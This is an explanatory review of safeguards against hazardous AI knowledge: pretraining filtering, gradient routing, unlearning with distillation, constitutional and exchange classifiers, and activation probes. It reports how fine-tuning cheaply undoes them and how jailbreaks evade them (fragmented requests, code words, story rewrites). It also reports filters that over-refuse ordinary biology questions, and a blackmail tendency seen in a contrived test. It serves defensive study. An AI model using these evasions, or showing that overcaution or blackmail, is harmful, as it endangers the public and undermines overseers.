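The training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, or 3.7% of its 3.7 billion tokens. Undoing SGTM or strict filtering took about two-thirds as much biology text, which is close to learning the subject again. Undoing RMU took about a tenth of the original amount.

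Removal with SGTM did not last longer than removal with strict filtering, but SGTM preserved more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It also needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. Part of its resistance to fine-tuning may come from producing a slightly weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, its advantage over the milder filter disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

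### Modules that switch on and off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several topics at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each topic. For example, text about virology trains the virology module, while the general weights learn from it less often or not at all. During training on general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the network works well whichever modules are present later.

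The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four topics: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, which stood in for specialised dual-use code. Deleting a topic's module removed the topic almost as well as leaving its text out of training, and the removal was about as resistant to fine-tuning. By contrast, fine-tuning almost completely reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its guesses evenly on forget-set text.

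One training run with four modules yields 16 versions of the model, according to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. A company could give a vetted biosecurity laboratory the version with virology knowledge and everyone else the version without it. This saves computation only if the developer wants several versions, since a single filtered model also needs just one run. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the hazardous modules first, because a user could switch them back on. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in its production models.

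A simpler approach did nearly as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered text, then trained a separate low-rank adapter for each hazardous topic, which a developer could withhold. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when all four were active. GRAM also removed more when the researchers deleted the labels from half the training data. That test put filtering at a disadvantage because the researchers treated all unlabelled text as harmless, whereas a real developer would run a classifier on everything. The missing labels were also random, while a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text.

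All these results measure how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether a model without its virology module could still help someone with a virology task.

### Copying an unlearned teacher

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied an unlearning method (gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU) to each of their bilingual and arithmetic models, then distilled the result into a student with random starting weights. In every case the student relearned the forgotten skill more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

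The student starts with no knowledge and has only the teacher's outputs to copy. If the teacher gives "green" the same probability as every other colour, the student cannot learn the lighthouse's colour from those outputs, even if the teacher's middle layers still compute it. But this works only if the teacher's outputs resemble those of a model that never learned the colour. If the teacher gives "green" a probability of zero and every other colour a plausible one, it reveals the answer, because green is the only colour ruled out. MaxEnt is safer in this respect because it aims for equal probabilities.

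Distilling into a completely new network costs about as much as training one. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_teacher + αβ*N*.

Here θ is the weights, *N* is random noise, α sets the amount of damage, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22. Distillation then repairs the abilities that appear in the teacher's outputs. Greater damage made the erasure last longer, but the repair took more training.

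At its strongest, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for 0.01% of the training data, because only the unlearning step uses them and the distillation step runs on unlabelled text.

The evidence from a real pretrained model is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, with α = 0.25. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's MMLU score fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute these results to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. Nobody yet knows whether full repair would make UNDO match filtering at this size.

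### Why tendencies are harder

Filtering seems to work much less well for tendencies than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with enough bad examples could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive without specialised knowledge. Exposure to harmful text may also help a model to recognise and avoid it.

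Filtering the examples used in fine-tuning can also fail. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had acquired by imitating a teacher model's answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data did not remove these two traits, but having a different model write the answers did.

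The teacher's answers had evidently passed on the traits, although Engels and Nanda could not identify which features of the data were responsible. Using distillation to remove tendencies therefore calls for caution. A tendency could leave faint traces in many apparently harmless answers, whereas a hidden fact may never appear in the teacher's outputs. UNDO's experiments did not test this, because they covered a language, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge.

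### The protein-model study

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that data filtering could be undone for less than $80. Protein language models treat a protein as a string of amino acids and learn by filling in hidden ones. Their developers usually release the weights, and some have cited filtering to justify this, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

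The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. In the largest model, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.12 for viral proteins, though much of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size.

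Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which Maiwald and colleagues price at $47 to $79. In its summary, the institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

The further training used similar amounts of compute in the protein and language models, so their results may not conflict. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens took about 13 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50. By the same rule, the largest protein model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, more than the language model received. The comparison is rough, because the protein models had to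 match an unfiltered model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stopped after two passes through their forget set.

The two studies differ mainly in what they compare filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with edits to finished models, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with the resources an attacker could have. Filtering can last ten times as long as unlearning and still take few resources to undo. The protein study did not test unlearning, so it provides no evidence that unlearning would work better.

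Data availability is a more important difference. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting them out of their estimate. For hazardous text, O'Brien and colleagues expect that cost to be the main obstacle. Restricting access to data might therefore protect protein models better than filtering alone. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, the models mostly lost performance on those families, which suggests that they could not easily use data from related viruses to make up for what was missing.

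Permitted data also differed in how much it restored. Wikipedia text restored nothing in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, but fine-tuning the largest filtered protein model on measurements of non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral ones from 0.14 to 0.21. An unfiltered model given the same training still scored 0.09 higher. The difference between the two results makes sense because all proteins follow the same physical rules, while a general encyclopedia rarely contains clues to specialised facts about viruses.

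Other work on biological models casts doubt on whether filtering is enough on its own. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that linear probes could find dual-use signals in the models' activations without any fine-tuning. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but does not block it. Undoing a filter has so far taken time and skill, but it will take less of both as AI agents get better at training models.

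### Cost, label errors and scale

The methods require different things of a developer. The table compares the largest model tested with each method, the cost, and the effect of hazardous text that the labels miss.

| Method | Largest model | Cost | Effect of missed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Under 1% more computation, and some harmless text | The model learns from it as usual |
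| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | A small fraction of training computation, and less harmless text | The model learns from it as usual |
| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5–6% more computation | Mostly goes into the reserved weights |
| GRAM (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | One run for all versions | Mostly goes into the matching module |
| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | 2 billion | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | Matters little if the teacher has unlearned the topic |

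Only UNDO can start from an existing model. The others require the developer to choose the topics before training, and correcting a mistake in that choice requires another training run.

Label errors are a serious problem for filtering. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still filter effectively if they lowered its threshold to flag more text, although this also removes more harmless material. Larger models may need better classifiers. Shilov and colleagues cite work on data poisoning in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. With SGTM, leakage fell as models grew, but Shilov and colleagues measured it only up to 64 million parameters.

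The studies disagree about whether larger models need proportionally more or less fine-tuning to recover. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of tokens needed rose with model size. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model on the same amount of data.

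With GRAM, filtering and token filtering, the gap between a model with the topic and one without it widens as models grow. But Roland and colleagues note that even after deletion, their larger models were still better at the removed topics than their smaller ones. A large model without its virology module could therefore still exceed a fixed level of danger in virology, so a developer who wants to keep a model below that level has to test for it directly.

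## When does erasure beat filtering inputs and outputs?

A developer who leaves virology out of the training data has to choose the topic before training, and every user then gets a model without virology. Filtering inputs and outputs avoids both problems because it leaves the model unchanged and uses separate classifiers to block unwanted requests or answers. The developer can correct a classifier after release, or switch it off for a trusted laboratory. But a classifier protects only while the developer controls the computers that run the model.

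### Checking the request and the answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers as filters, using examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids purifying restricted ones. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these and by adding known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

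The input classifier checks the whole request before the model answers. The output classifier scores the answer while the model writes it, estimating at each token how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the system cannot restart a stopped answer, one false alarm is enough to ruin a harmless one. Training therefore shifts gradually from the score *s*ₜ of each token to the highest score so far:

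*p*ₜ = (1 − ω)·*s*ₜ + ω·max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. With scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.8, the answer stops at the second token, and the later drop to 0.3 makes no difference.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, the guarded model blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of the classifiers' training. Safety training alone blocked 14%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000.

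Sharma and colleagues also paid outside testers to attack an earlier, stricter version. About 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. None got the model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Those hours of testing were therefore spent on a different version from the one with the low refusal rate.

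Sharma and colleagues argue that partial leaks matter less than they seem, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are probably not independent, since a prompt that works for one may well work for the next, and an attacker can try again after a failure.

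### Judging the answer in its context

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described two weaknesses of this design. Some attacks scattered a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, so the input classifier didn't detect it. Others had the model write in code words, which the output classifier didn't recognise because it received only the answer. Such attacks also made the model less capable. On a hard science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one attack and 49% under another. This wide variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

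Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. To save compute, they first screened exchanges with a classifier that needs less of it and passed on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, this first classifier is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk attack is one that got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

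| System | Added compute, relative to the first row | High-risk attacks found | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 380 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 360 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 500 |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The evidence that the last system is also the hardest to break is weaker. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The paper's introduction also overstates the benefit of the new techniques by comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. In the side-by-side comparison, the older design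 refused 0.073% of requests, and two of the newer systems refused fewer than the final one did.

No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage classifier, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Reading the model's own activations

A probe takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

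Training such a probe to work during an answer takes some care because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on that sentence, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss in proportion to exp(*z*), where *z* is the averaged score. A position with an averaged score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

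Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that simple probes fail on long texts. For example, if an attack of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, sits in a prompt whose other 99,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt classifies it as harmless. Their selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which here is 5. Taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a long text offers many chances for one. One variant flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

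The table gives error rates for a simple averaging probe, the selected probe, and a full language model prompted to act as a classifier.

| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
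| Requests placed in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests that escalate over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe did about as well as the language model overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. But it missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

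A false-alarm rate of 0.7% is also too high for a probe that blocks requests by itself. If 100 requests in a million are attacks, the probe catches about 91 of them and flags about 7,000 harmless requests, so only 1.3% of the requests it flags are attacks. Researchers at both companies therefore pair probes with a slower classifier. Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of requests for which the probe's output was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the comparison has a wide margin of error.

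Each probe also has to be built for a particular model and purpose. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe with a fixed policy for a specific model, and notes that covering biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests. It leaves open whether probes would work against a model that tries to evade them.

### Simple filters on unlearning benchmarks

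In 2024, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues tested whether much simpler filters could match unlearning on unlearning benchmarks (*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*). On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, they had GPT-4 check each answer for the names of the authors to be forgotten. This blocked 92% to 98% of the answers it should have blocked and almost none of the others. Searching for the names as plain text did about as well, because nearly every question in TOFU names its author. This makes TOFU a poor test of whether unlearning is worth the extra effort.

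WMDP was harder to filter because its questions are multiple choice, so an output filter would have only a letter to check. Thaker and colleagues therefore used a small Llama 2 model to classify each question as suitable or unsuitable for a general college exam. For unsuitable questions, they prompted the main model to give a random incorrect answer. The table compares this filter with published results for RMU on the same main model.

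| | WMDP-Bio | MMLU virology | MMLU overall | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 63.7% | 52.4% | 58.1% | 7.3 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 25.9% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Filter | 47.5% | 48.2% | 56.6% | 6.5 |

The filter suppressed only about half as much hazardous biology as RMU did, but it left ordinary virology almost intact. The classifier had not been trained for the task, so a better one would probably have improved both results.

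The study assumed that users ask plain questions and don't try to get around the filter. It found that when a Llama 2 model not trained for filtering had to check answers against ten names instead of two, the share of permitted questions answered correctly fell from 75% to 10%. Training a small classifier for each list fixed this. *GUARD* (2025) extends the idea by detecting and restricting content meant to be forgotten while the model generates its answer.

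### Refusals against lost points

We measure a filter's side effects in wrongly refused requests and an edit's in lost benchmark points, so comparing them requires some assumptions. For example, we can assume a million harmless requests, of which 10,000 are ordinary questions about virology.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 500 requests per million. Some of those refusals were presumably right, so 500 is an upper limit on mistaken refusals. Even if all 500 were virology questions, 95% of virology questions would still get an answer.

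RMU lowered accuracy on virology by 26.5 points. If users' questions resembled the test, 2,650 of the 10,000 virology requests would lose a correct answer. The edit would do less damage than the filter only if virology made up less than about 0.19% of all requests, since 500/0.265 is roughly 1,900 requests in a million. This ignores RMU's one-point drop on MMLU as a whole. If that drop also applied to the other 990,000 requests, it would add 9,900 wrong answers, though most chatbot requests are quite unlike exam questions.

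A refusal is also easier to deal with than a wrong answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere. Thaker and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to unlearn information tended to produce made-up answers, while prompts and filters more reliably produced explicit refusals.

The filter does better in this comparison partly because it dates from 2026 and the edit from 2024. Newer edits such as RepSelect hardly change the overall MMLU score, though virology scores could fall without moving that average much. A cautious filter can also cause far more than 500 refusals per million, as Anthropic's customers found in the summer of 2026.

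### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable handed risky requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than simply refusing them. Opus 4.8 was not capable enough to complete these requests.

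*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filter initially diverted almost all biology questions to the weaker model, and that Anthropic accepted the false alarms. The filter diverted even the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

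In biology, harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. As Constantin points out, producing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Erasing knowledge of pathogens and toxins would take it away from the people who make vaccines and drugs.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Correcting a model in the same way after its biology knowledge had been erased would have meant teaching it biology again, with no easy way to leave out the dangerous parts.

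Filters can also lower benchmark scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's results for the next version, Fable 5.1. The model's cybersecurity safeguards lowered its score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The blog also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the weaker model to which the safeguards divert requests. Diverting a request therefore limits what an attacker can gain but may make an attack easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

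Anthropic kept the arrangement in November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

Erasure could produce a similar pair of products, but it would need either two sets of weights or removable modules like those in GRAM. With filters, Anthropic can give a laboratory access to Mythos, or withdraw it, without changing the model. But Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so anyone who stole them would get the model without its filters.

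### What each attacker can get around

A good filter is usually a better choice than erasure when an attacker can only send prompts. The developer can update the filter daily as new jailbreaks appear, and it doesn't damage the model's knowledge. Reworded prompts can also get past unlearning, and a developer who finds a leak has to edit the model again and check it for new damage.

The argument for erasure over filtering is that it could also protect against attacks nobody has found yet. A universal jailbreak gives access to everything the filter blocked, but if the model lacks the knowledge, the jailbreak can only recover what the user or a search tool supplies. Models that never learned the material have this advantage far more than edited models, which mostly still contain it.

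With a fine-tuning service, the customer can change the weights but the provider still runs the model. A few dozen training steps undo most unlearning but don't affect a separate classifier. The provider can screen the uploaded examples and keep checking requests and answers after training. Fine-tuning does weaken two parts of this defence. It changes the activations, so the provider has to retest any probe that depends on them. A customer might also train the model to answer in a private code. An exchange classifier can decode code words that the conversation explains, but here the explanation would be in the weights instead of the conversation.

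Someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can run the model without any filter, so the only protection left is for the model itself to lack the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. Most edits to finished models also give little protection in this case. Leaving the material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but even that only makes an attack harder.

For privacy, the developer may have a duty to delete somebody's data as well as to keep it from users. A filter leaves the data's influence in the weights. Thaker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning has not clearly met the legal standard either. They also point out that if a developer has already published the original weights, unlearning the data in a later version cannot remove it from the published ones.

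### Flattery has no forbidden words

Filters are poorly suited to tendencies such as sycophancy. "Your proof is correct" is flattery only if the proof is wrong, so a classifier would have to check the proof, which is the task the user gave the model. Blocking the flattering answer would also leave the user with no assessment, so the system would need a second model to write a better answer.

For sycophancy, changing the model through further training or steering is a more natural remedy than filtering. Such edits are easily undone, but this matters less than it does for hazardous knowledge, because most users don't want to bring the flattery back. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI needed a change that would hold up in ordinary conversations on its own servers, and it could have repeated the edit after each round of training. An edit that ten fine-tuning examples can undo might have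 been good enough, provided it didn't also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests or make it needlessly critical.

Abuse is an intermediate case between flattery and weapons. An output classifier can catch much abusive text because recognising it doesn't require checking facts, whereas the edits tested so far do not hold up well against fine-tuning. Filtering the output is therefore reasonable for a closed model, but a developer who releases the weights has no good option yet.

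### Should developers also filter the training data?

Supporters of filtering training data argue that it is one of the few safeguards users of open-weight models cannot switch off. The strongest objection is that Maiwald and colleagues reversed the effects of filtering in protein models with few resources. However, they could use public data, and good training text on hazardous biology is harder to get. Filtering also achieves little if people can already download an equally capable unfiltered model.

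For closed models, the case for removing knowledge depends on how likely the weights are to leak and how many legitimate users need that knowledge. In its system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. If the model had been trained on filtered data, anyone who stole its weights would at least have to supply the missing knowledge. But filtering would also take that knowledge away from the vetted laboratories to which Anthropic offers Mythos. Those laboratories could look up facts by connecting the filtered model to a database of restricted papers, but the model may reason less well about a subject it wasn't trained on.

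Filtering training data and filtering inputs can also compensate for each other's gaps. A model that never learned hazardous biology can still use a passage pasted into the prompt, and an input classifier can block that passage. The classifier will miss some requests, but the model's lack of knowledge limits the damage.

A second layer adds less protection when it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and an edited model gives a useful answer to 20%. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through. If every attack that beats the classifier also beats the edit, 5% get through, the same as with the classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks. A filter and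 an edit may fail on many of the same requests, since unusual wording can defeat both. A filter and a gap in the training data should have fewer failures in common, because rewording a question cannot supply an answer that the model never learned.
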